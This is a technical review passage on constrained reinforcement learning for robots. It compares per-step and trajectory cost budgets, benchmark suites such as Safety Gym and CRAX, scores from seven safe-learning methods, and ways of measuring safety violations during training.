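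In simulated tasks with a cost limit of zero, SCPO generally came close to zero cost, while CPO and other methods did not. Which method looks safer can depend on the kind of limit. In a humanoid test, SCPO had the lowest cost per step but a higher total cost than several other methods, because its cautious detours made episodes longer. For example, violations on 1% of 1,000 steps total 10, while violations on 2% of 400 steps total 8.

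For environments with finitely many states, Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, bound the violations during learning. Each state has a cost $c(s)$ and is unsafe if this exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Their measure works like the summed violation of a budget, but counts the excess at every step:

$$\sum_{k}\sum_{t}\max\big(0,\;c(s_t^k)-\tau\big)$$

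where $s_t^k$ is the state at step $t$ of episode $k$.

A state that is harmless in itself, such as a slippery ramp above the stairs, can still leave no safe way out. The SUCBVI algorithm finds such states by working backwards from the last step. It marks a state as potentially unsafe if every action there might lead to a state it has already marked. It then plans the most rewarding route through the remaining states.

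SUCBVI assumes no known safe actions, so it can't avoid violations from the start. At first it treats every state as safe, and it learns about a dangerous transition only by experiencing it. With high probability, the total violation over $T$ steps is at most about

$$\sqrt{ST}+S^2AH^2$$

for $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least a fixed gap, $S/\text{gap}$ replaces the first term and the total stops growing with $T$, apart from logarithmic factors.

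With 100 states, four actions and ten steps per episode, the second term is four million. A single step adds at most 1 to the violation, so the bound is uninformative for the first 400,000 episodes, even ignoring its constants. However, Xiong and colleagues prove that the growth with $\sqrt{ST}$ is unavoidable in the worst case: any algorithm that earns a reasonable reward in every environment must have a violation of at least this order in some environment.

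### Can survival stand in for a budget?

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues try to link the two views in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Whenever a step has a cost $c$, their method multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by $e^{-\lambda c}$, as if the agent had survived the step only with that probability. On Safety-Gymnasium tasks, they convert the budget $d$ into a per-step threshold of $d(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.25 for a budget of 25 and $\gamma=0.99$.

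The method never tracks the total cost, so it can keep the average total within a budget only if that average can be calculated from the probability of survival. This is possible if total costs follow an exponential distribution, where each further unit of cost makes a trajectory rarer by the same factor. An average cost of at most $d$ is then equivalent to a survival probability of at least $1/(1+\lambda d)$, or about 17% when $\lambda=0.2$ and $d=25$.

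For other distributions, the correspondence can fail badly. If 20% of trajectories have zero cost and the rest have a cost of 1,000 each, the survival probability is 20%, which passes the test, but the average cost is 800. Once a trajectory has almost no chance of survival, further cost barely changes the overall survival probability.

Milosevic and colleagues found the closest match on two running tasks. The clearest mismatch was on CarButton, a navigation task, where the cost curve had a nearly exponential shape but the wrong height. In tests with several fixed values of $\lambda$, the method either exceeded the budget or lost most of its reward. On PointGoal, neither version of the method met the budget after a million steps, but one did after three million. The method discourages costly actions without forbidding them, so it offers no hard guarantee for single steps.

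### When the agent avoids its goal

Reducing future rewards after a violation can also discourage the agent from finishing its task. *SCoCaT* (Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues, 2026) shows this in simulated spacecraft docking. It starts from an existing method, Constraints as Terminations (CaT), which treats each violation as a chance that the episode ends. The craft had to dock within a centimetre of its target and obey a strict speed limit over the last half metre.

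The agent learned to hover just outside the docking position. Suppose hovering and docking both earn 1 per step, but the docked craft has a 30% chance of termination at every step. With $\gamma=0.99$, hovering forever is worth 100 and staying docked only 2.3. Docking would have to earn about 44 times as much per step to match hovering. This calculation exaggerates the problem, because a craft that docks slowly enough breaks no speed limit. But the agent has to discover slow docking first, and its early attempts are too fast.

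In simulation, CaT met 99.4% of its safety constraints on a floating platform but almost never docked. Arora and colleagues added a second critic that predicts how long the craft will stay correctly docked and ignores the artificial terminations. With this critic, the craft held the docking position for the required 100 steps in 91% of episodes and met 98.8% of the constraints. Adding a docking bonus to the ordinary reward, instead of using a second critic, made speed violations 37 times as frequent.

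In a harder satellite simulation, the new method docked in 61% of episodes, CaT in none, and an unconstrained agent in 93%. One of the new method's five training runs never reached the docking area. On the physical platform, the new method docked in three of four trials and CaT in none of four, but both methods exceeded the limit on turning speed most of the time. An agent can score well on safety by never attempting the dangerous part of its task.

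### Which limit suits which harm

A limit at every step suits tasks where a single event, such as hitting a person or dropping a glass, can cause irreversible harm. It works best with a filter, provided the designers know how the robot moves and which states are safe. If they don't, a chance constraint on the whole trajectory at least makes the remaining risk explicit.

A trajectory budget suits fuel, wear and exposure to radiation, where only the total matters. If the tank must never run dry, the budget has to hold on every trajectory, but for wear spread over thousands of trips it only has to hold on average.

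Many robots need both a limit at every step and a limit over the whole trajectory. The delivery robot could have a strict limit on the force of any contact and a limit on the total number of gentle touches. A motor heats up under load and cools during rest, so neither a fixed limit on each action nor a simple total suits it. The designer can instead add the motor's temperature to the state and limit that at every step.

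## Which benchmark tasks test trajectory budgets, and what do their scores show?

Most experiments on trajectory budgets use the same few simulated tasks, usually with a budget of 25 per episode. Even on these shared tasks, how methods rank also depends on the size of the budget, how costs are counted, the number of training runs and settings unrelated to safety.

### Goal, Push and Button

OpenAI's Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues described in 2019, introduced three navigation tasks that are still in wide use. The simplest robot, Point, can turn and drive forwards or backwards on a flat floor, and it senses nearby objects with a simulated laser scanner. It earns reward for getting closer to its target and a bonus for reaching it, after which a new target appears at random. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint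 Inference*, describe the tasks in order of difficulty:

| Task | What Point has to do | What it has to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | reach a marked spot | hazard zones on the floor, vases |
| Push | push a box to a marked spot | hazard zones, pillars |
| Button | press the correct button out of several | hazard zones, wrong buttons, moving obstacles called gremlins |

A step costs 1 if the robot hits an obstacle or is inside a hazard zone, and 0 otherwise. Here is an invented episode of Goal:

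| Steps | What happens | Cost | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | Point drives towards the first target | 0 | 0 |
| 100–107 | It clips the edge of a hazard zone | 8 | 8 |
| 108–349 | It reaches two targets | 0 | 8 |
| 350–363 | It takes a short cut through another zone | 14 | 22 |
| 364–899 | It reaches three more targets | 0 | 22 |
| 900–904 | It pushes against a vase | 5 | 27 |
| 905–999 | It heads for the next target | 0 | 27 |

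The total is 2 over a budget of 25. Since the constraint applies to the average, an episode with a cost of 23 would offset the excess. The count does not measure how hard the robot hit the vase. It also favours speed, because a robot that crosses a hazard zone in seven steps incurs half the cost of one that takes 14.

An agent can avoid most of the hazard zones and still earn nearly as much reward. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) plots two episodes of its own version of Goal. The agent without a constraint drove straight through the zones and reached 33 targets, while the agent with one drove around most of the zones and reached 31.

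### Speed limits, traffic and recorded data

Safety-Gymnasium, which Ji and colleagues released in 2023, extends Safety Gym with more tasks and robots. In its velocity tasks, a simulated robot such as a one-legged hopper, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid earns reward for running forward, and each step above a speed limit adds 1 to the trajectory's total cost. The ant's limit is 2.62 metres per second, and a budget of 25 lets it exceed this limit on 2.5% of the steps in a 1,000-step trajectory. These tasks test a narrower skill than Goal, because the robot has to limit its speed but doesn't have to find a safe route.

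Bullet Safety Gym (2022) uses a different physics simulator. Its robots, including a ball and a car, circle close to a boundary, gather objects or drive to a target. Hazra and colleagues compared methods on it with a budget of 25, and most methods had trouble finding a consistently safe policy. Their method, IP3O, came closest to meeting the budget on most of the tasks, but with some loss of reward.

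MetaDrive simulates road traffic, where crashing or leaving the road counts as unsafe. Hazra and colleagues used it to train several cars at once for 2,000 episodes. They treated reward as the main objective and found that IP3O's total reward was comparable to that of two other methods. This comparison gives little evidence about trajectory budgets because it covers reward, not cost.

The Real-World RL Suite, from researchers at Google, takes standard control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart and adds the difficulties of physical machines, including delays, sensor noise and limits on quantities such as joint angles and speeds. At each step it reports which limits the agent has broken, so a designer can set a separate budget for each limit.

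DSRL is a collection of recorded trajectories from Safety-Gymnasium, Bullet Safety Gym and MetaDrive, for agents that learn from recordings alone. In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use DSRL to test a single trained policy under several budgets. The policy takes a desired reward and a desired cost as inputs, so the designer can change the budget without retraining. They also bound how far the actual results can be from these targets. The bound is roughly inversely proportional to the share of recorded trajectories that match the targets. If only one recording in a thousand combines a high reward with a low cost, a policy given both as targets may produce results far from them.

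### Eight tasks in CRAX

CRAX, which Tomilin and colleagues introduced in June 2026, has eight tasks with three difficulty levels each. The table lists the robot they used for each task in their main tests.

| Task | Robot | Aim | What incurs a cost | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Point | reach targets | entering hazard zones, hitting solid obstacles | 1,000 |
| Push | Point | push a block to a target | as in Goal | 2,000 |
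| Circle | Point | circle a fixed centre | leaving the permitted area, touching hazards | 1,000 |
| Velocity | humanoid | run forward | exceeding a speed limit | 2,000 |
| Height | humanoid | move forward under a low ceiling | rising above a height limit | 1,000 |
| Pathway | two-legged walker | walk along a path | stepping into hazard zones, falling | 2,000 |
| Lift | six-legged spider | walk forward | putting certain feet on the floor | 500 |
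| Reach | arm with two links | reach a target | moving any part of the arm over a hazard | 200 |

Tomilin and colleagues group the costs into five types of constraint: hazards, speed, height, contact with the floor and boundaries. Some costs are all or nothing, as in Safety Gym, while others grow with the size of the breach. In a round hazard zone of radius $r_i$, a robot at distance $d_i$ from the centre incurs a cost proportional to

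$$\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{d_i}{r_i}\Big)$$

With a weight of 1, a robot that crosses the zone through its centre in ten equal steps incurs costs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on the way in and the same costs in reverse order on the way out. The total is 5, compared with 10 under the all-or-nothing rule. Because the graded cost falls toward the edge, the agent can also use it to learn which way leads out of the zone.

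Each task gets harder at higher levels, mainly in one way. Goal has 12, then 16, then 20 hazards, the spider must keep two, then three, then four of its six feet off the ground, and the humanoid's speed limit drops by a quarter and then by half.

The budget is 25 on every task, but episodes range from 200 to 2,000 steps, so the limit is much stricter on some tasks than on others. If each costly step adds 1 to the total, the arm can incur cost on 12.5% of its steps without exceeding the budget, and the humanoid on only 1.25%.

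The main advantage of CRAX is its speed, which comes from running both the simulation and the learning on a graphics processor. On three tasks shared by both suites, it reached between 340,000 and about a million steps per second, 25 to 180 times the peak of Safety-Gymnasium on the same machine. The full set of tests took two weeks on one chip. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that it would have taken almost a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

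In a check of one inherited task, the ant with a speed limit, a Lagrangian method ended with a reward of about 3,000 and a cost close to 25 in both suites, although it learned faster in CRAX. The navigation tasks in CRAX are deliberately harder than the originals, so their scores can't be compared with older ones.

### The 2026 comparison of seven methods

Tomilin and colleagues trained plain PPO and seven methods for limiting cost, with ten runs per task and 500 million steps per run. PPOCost subtracts a fixed penalty for cost from the reward. PPOLag adjusts the penalty with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, and PPOPID adjusts it with a PID controller. PPOSauté is a version of Sauté RL. P3O increases its penalty while the cost is over budget, FOCOPS limits the size of each update much as CPO does, and CRPO switches between raising reward and lowering cost.

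Each method faced 24 tests, covering eight tasks at three levels each. The first column of numbers shows how many tests a method won by earning the highest reward among methods with an average cost below 25. The last column is based on the same published averages, but with a slightly looser limit of 27.

| Method | Highest safe reward | Average cost below 25 | Average cost at most 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
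| P3O | 8 | 17 | 21 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 20 | 23 |
| CRPO | 3 | 14 | 21 |
| PPOLag | 2 | 23 | 24 |
| PPO, no constraint | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| PPOPID | 1 | 19 | 24 |
| PPOCost | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| PPOSauté | 1 | 6 | 6 |

No method was best on every task. PPOLag met the budget most reliably but often earned little reward, while P3O and FOCOPS most often earned the highest safe reward.

The results in the last column depend heavily on the pass mark, because methods that aim for a cost of 25 tend to end up just above or just below it. On the easiest level of Goal, FOCOPS earned the highest reward, 37.2, but its average cost was 25.1, so PPOLag won with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. In a shorter test with three runs and the same settings, FOCOPS had a cost of 24.8 and would have passed. A difference this small doesn't show which agent is safer.

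Settings unrelated to safety can matter more than the choice of method. In the main comparison on the easiest level of Push, FOCOPS earned a reward of 64 and PPOLag earned 27. Tomilin and colleagues then tightened PPO's limit on how far one update can change the probability of an action, from 30% to 10%. This raised the rewards of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O from between 25 and 34 to about 81, above FOCOPS's 64, while their costs stayed close to 25.

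The results for FOCOPS also differ between benchmarks. In CRAX, it did well at navigation but learned almost nothing with legged robots. Its humanoid earned a reward of 228, compared with 2,443 for PPOLag. In the velocity tests by Hazra and colleagues, FOCOPS earned more reward than IP3O with the ant and the cheetah but exceeded the budget. Its failure on legged robots in CRAX may therefore come from the settings or the particular tasks rather than the method itself.

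Using few runs makes all such rankings less certain. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method 20 times on the easiest levels and calculated how precise the average would have been with fewer runs. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the average with two runs, ±40% with three, and ±22% with five. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, because the first three happened to agree. Many comparisons of safe learning methods use five runs, so a 10% difference in reward between two methods is often within the error.

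The agents in these tests received exact measurements of their own motion or readings from simulated sensors. With camera images as input, no method, including plain PPO, learned useful behaviour on five of the eight tasks. On Goal, Push and Circle, images lowered the reward and made it harder to meet the budget.

### Five ways to measure safety

Suppose two hypothetical agents each train for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps with a budget of 25. Agent A touches obstacles on 200 separate steps in each of its first 100 episodes, and on 20 separate steps in each later episode. Throughout training, Agent B has five separate costly steps in nine out of ten episodes, and in the tenth it gets stuck in a hazard zone for 120 steps in a row.

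| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final average cost per episode | 20 | 16.5 | B |
| Cost rate (total training cost divided by training steps) | 0.038 | 0.0165 | B |
| Largest cost of any training episode | 200 | 120 | B |
| Tail cost (average of the worst 10% of final episodes) | 20 | 120 | A |
| Longest run of costly steps, as a share of the episode, in the worst 10% of training episodes | 0.001 | 0.12 | A |

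Both final policies meet the budget on average. Agent B looks safer by the first three measures, but an owner who worries about a robot getting stuck in a dangerous place would prefer agent A. A training curve could hide this problem completely, because agent B's cost is a flat line at 16.5 if each point averages ten episodes.

The last measure is a simple version of expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), which Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) use in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*. They divide the longest unbroken run of costly steps in each trajectory by the trajectory's length, take the highest value in each batch of trajectories, and average these values over the batches. They score each third of training separately, and in their experiments each score includes only the worst 10% of batches.

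Their results show that the choice of measure can also reverse a real comparison. They compared two Lagrangian methods on a Circle task from Safety-Gymnasium with a budget of 25. One builds on TRPO, which learns only from its latest trajectories, and the other builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), which also reuses older data.

| Measure | TRPO with a multiplier | SAC with a multiplier |
|---|---|---|
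| Final average cost | 75 | 182 |
| Average cost of the worst half of final episodes | 140 | 202 |
| Cost rate over training | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| EMCC in the last third of training | 0.58 | 0.21 |

SAC broke the limit more often but in shorter stretches. Eckel and colleagues argue that long stretches are more harmful and that the agent learns less from them about where the unsafe region begins. Their argument is reasonable for a robot inside a fire, but less so for one that bumps into people, because 20 separate bumps may be worse than leaning against one person for 20 steps.

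EMCC also depends on the number of trajectories per batch, which affects this comparison. TRPO's batches contained 20 trajectories and SAC's only one, and the highest of 20 values tends to be higher than a single value. Suppose 1% of an agent's trajectories spend 80% of their time in one unbroken breach, and the rest have no cost. With one trajectory per batch, the worst 10% of batches average 0.08. With 20 per batch, about 18% of batches contain a bad trajectory, so the worst 10% average 0.8, which is ten times as high for the same behaviour.

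EMCC is useful only alongside the total cost, because an unsafe policy can also have a low EMCC. Eckel and colleagues designed a small test called Circle2D, in which the most rewarding point lies inside a circular forbidden region. The best safe position is in a narrow corridor that enters the circle from the far side. Episodes last 50 steps and the budget is 5. On the three levels where the agent can enter the forbidden region, the policy trained by TRPO with a multiplier drove straight through it. Its path was short, so it had the lowest EMCC of the five methods later in training, but its final cost was about 9.

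Episodes that end early cause a different error. A hopper that falls over after 50 steps can't have a cost above 50, even if it was speeding the whole time. Early in training on the hopper's speed task, TRPO with a multiplier had lower costs per episode than a version of SAC with a log barrier, but its episodes were much shorter. TRPO's EMCC was higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.76, because EMCC divides by trajectory length.

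When no violation is acceptable, a stricter measure sets the reward of any episode with a violation to 0. Wagner and colleagues used this measure to evaluate SB-TRPO. On the hardest level of Goal, the method CUP earned an ordinary reward of 7.2, compared with 2.4 for SB-TRPO. But only 15% of CUP's episodes had no violations, so its reward under the stricter measure was 0.95, compared with 1.6 for SB-TRPO.

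### Discounted budgets and undiscounted scores

Many methods define their constraint with discounted costs, but the benchmarks usually report the plain sum. The two can be very different. If a cost of 25 is spread evenly over 1,000 steps, each step costs 0.025 on average, and with $\gamma=0.99$ the discounted total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{999}0.99^t\times0.025\approx2.5$$

A policy whose cost of 250 is spread evenly over the episode would therefore meet a discounted budget of 25. In the invented Goal episode, the plain total is 27 and the discounted total is about 3.2, nearly all of it from the first hazard zone. The five steps against the vase add less than 0.001.

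No single conversion from an undiscounted budget to a discounted one works for every policy. A designer who wants an undiscounted total cost of at most 25 could set the discounted budget to 2.5, but this is right only if costs are spread evenly over the trajectory.

Tomilin and colleagues also define the constraint with discounted costs but report undiscounted sums. Most of their methods largely avoid this mismatch because they adjust the penalty by comparing the average cost per step with the budget divided by the episode length. PPOSauté instead subtracts costs from a remaining budget, and its results depend heavily on the discount factor for that budget.

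On the easiest level of Goal, plain PPO has a cost of about 100 per episode. If that cost is spread evenly, discounting it at 0.99 reduces it to about 10, well within a budget of 25. PPOSauté behaved as if it had no constraint, with a cost of 94. With a discount factor of 0.999, the same cost of 100 would come to about 63. PPOSauté's cost fell to 0.2 with this factor, but its reward also fell, to slightly below zero.

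Reach has only 200 steps, so discounting removes less of the cost. With a discount factor of 0.99, plain PPO's cost of 85 becomes about 37, and PPOSauté kept its cost within the budget. With a factor of 0.95, plain PPO's discounted cost would be about 8, and PPOSauté's actual cost rose to 102. All four results are consistent with the budget of 25 applying to the discounted total. PPOSauté's poor ranking in the table may therefore reflect the discounting of costs more than any weakness in Sauté RL, which Sootla and colleagues tested without discounting costs.

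### How large should the budget be?

A budget that is too loose doesn't test whether an algorithm can limit costs. On the easiest levels of Height and Pathway, plain PPO meets the budget of 25 with average costs of 20 and 15, even though it ignores costs during training. It also has the highest safe reward in two of the 24 tests.

If the budget is too tight, all methods may fail to do the task. Li and colleagues normally set budgets of 5 for the velocity tasks, 20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button. To check whether different budgets were necessary, they repeated their experiments with a budget of 20 for every task. One of the four methods, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, observed the true costs. The others, including their own PbCRL, learned them from comparisons between trajectories. Each cell gives the average reward and then the average cost.

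| Method | Push, budget 35 | Push, budget 20 | Button, budget 40 | Button, budget 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a multiplier | 4.8, 36 | 1.8, 20 | 9.0, 38 | 2.6, 19 |
| PbCRL | 3.2, 35 | 1.8, 21 | 8.7, 38 | 1.8, 19 |
| PPO-BT | 4.1, 42 | 1.9, 28 | 9.0, 51 | 2.0, 26 |
| RLSF | 1.1, 20 | 0.7, 14 | −2.0, 4 | −2.7, 3 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the uniform budget drove rewards near zero on Push and Button, making the methods indistinguishable. The first three methods do have nearly identical rewards on Push, but their costs still differ. PPO-BT exceeded the limit by about 40% on Push and 30% on Button, while PPO with a multiplier met it on both tasks. A benchmark can therefore still identify unsafe methods when rewards are too similar to show which methods are useful.

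In the velocity tasks, by contrast, raising the budget from 5 to 20 increased the reward of PPO with a multiplier by only 1% to 7%, even though the agents used the extra budget.

Setting each budget to suit the difficulty of the task makes the scores more informative, but the owner of a delivery robot would set the limit according to how much damage is acceptable, even if a crowded building makes it hard to meet. Wagner and colleagues object for a similar reason to positive budgets where a violation would be catastrophic. When they gave the methods they had compared with SB-TRPO a budget of 15 instead of zero, the methods became much less safe on the easier tasks without earning much more reward. On the harder tasks, rewards rose modestly, with a clear loss of safety.

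Testing each method at several budgets avoids relying on results from just one. Tomilin and colleagues tested PPOLag at budgets of 15, 25 and 35. It adapted to all three, but its reward fell much more when the budget was cut from 25 to 15 than it rose when the budget was raised from 25 to 35.

### Do the tasks test safe exploration?

A final score leaves out the damage done during learning, which is a large omission because training is so long. On Goal, training lasts 500 million steps, or 500,000 episodes. An agent that averaged a cost of exactly 25 per episode throughout training would meet its budget and still accumulate a total cost of 12.5 million. CRAX's six-legged spider acts 20 times a second, so a physical version would have to walk nonstop for more than nine months to complete one training run.

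Tomilin and colleagues measure violations during training for four of the methods. They sum the violations, average them over training, and divide by the budget. With a budget of 25, a score of 0.5 means the cost exceeded the limit by 12.5 on average.

P3O had the most wins in the final comparison, and on the easiest levels it learned faster than PPOLag and PPOPID on five of the eight tasks. On those levels, however, it also had the highest violations of the four methods on every task except Circle. With the running humanoid, its average excess was larger than the budget itself. PPOPID violated the budget less than PPOLag on every task where either exceeded it, as its designers intended. All four methods met the humanoid's budget at the end, but only FOCOPS, which barely learned to run, stayed within it during training.

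These violations cause no damage, because a simulated robot can hit a vase repeatedly and remain intact. A hazard zone is a patch of floor that the robot can cross without ending the episode. On a physical robot, the first hard collision might break a sensor and end the experiment. The SOOPER race car's cost function reflected real damage more closely because it penalized the energy of each crash.

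Because accidents in simulation do no damage, researchers can also use training schemes that would make no sense on a physical robot. Tomilin and colleagues trained an agent without any constraint for half the available steps, then switched to a safe learning method. This improved results on Pathway, but on Reach every method except FOCOPS exceeded the budget after the switch. A more gradual scheme, which starts on the easiest level and moves up, helped most methods on Reach and improved results on Pathway and Height.

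Circle2D comes closer to testing exploration, because an agent can find the best safe position only by working its way around the forbidden region. On the first level where the agent can enter that region, only SAC with a log barrier reached the corridor and stayed within the budget. On the two harder levels, none of the five methods did both. Eckel and colleagues ran each method only three times, but the failures show that a low final cost can mean either that an agent explored the boundary carefully or that it stopped at the first harmless place it found.

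A stricter test would give every method the same backup policy and count violations from the first episode, as Wendl and colleagues did for SOOPER. CRAX starts its standard runs from untrained networks, which contain no information about what is dangerous. It also leaves out methods that learn a model of the environment, so its results can't show whether a backup policy prevents more damage than a better update rule.
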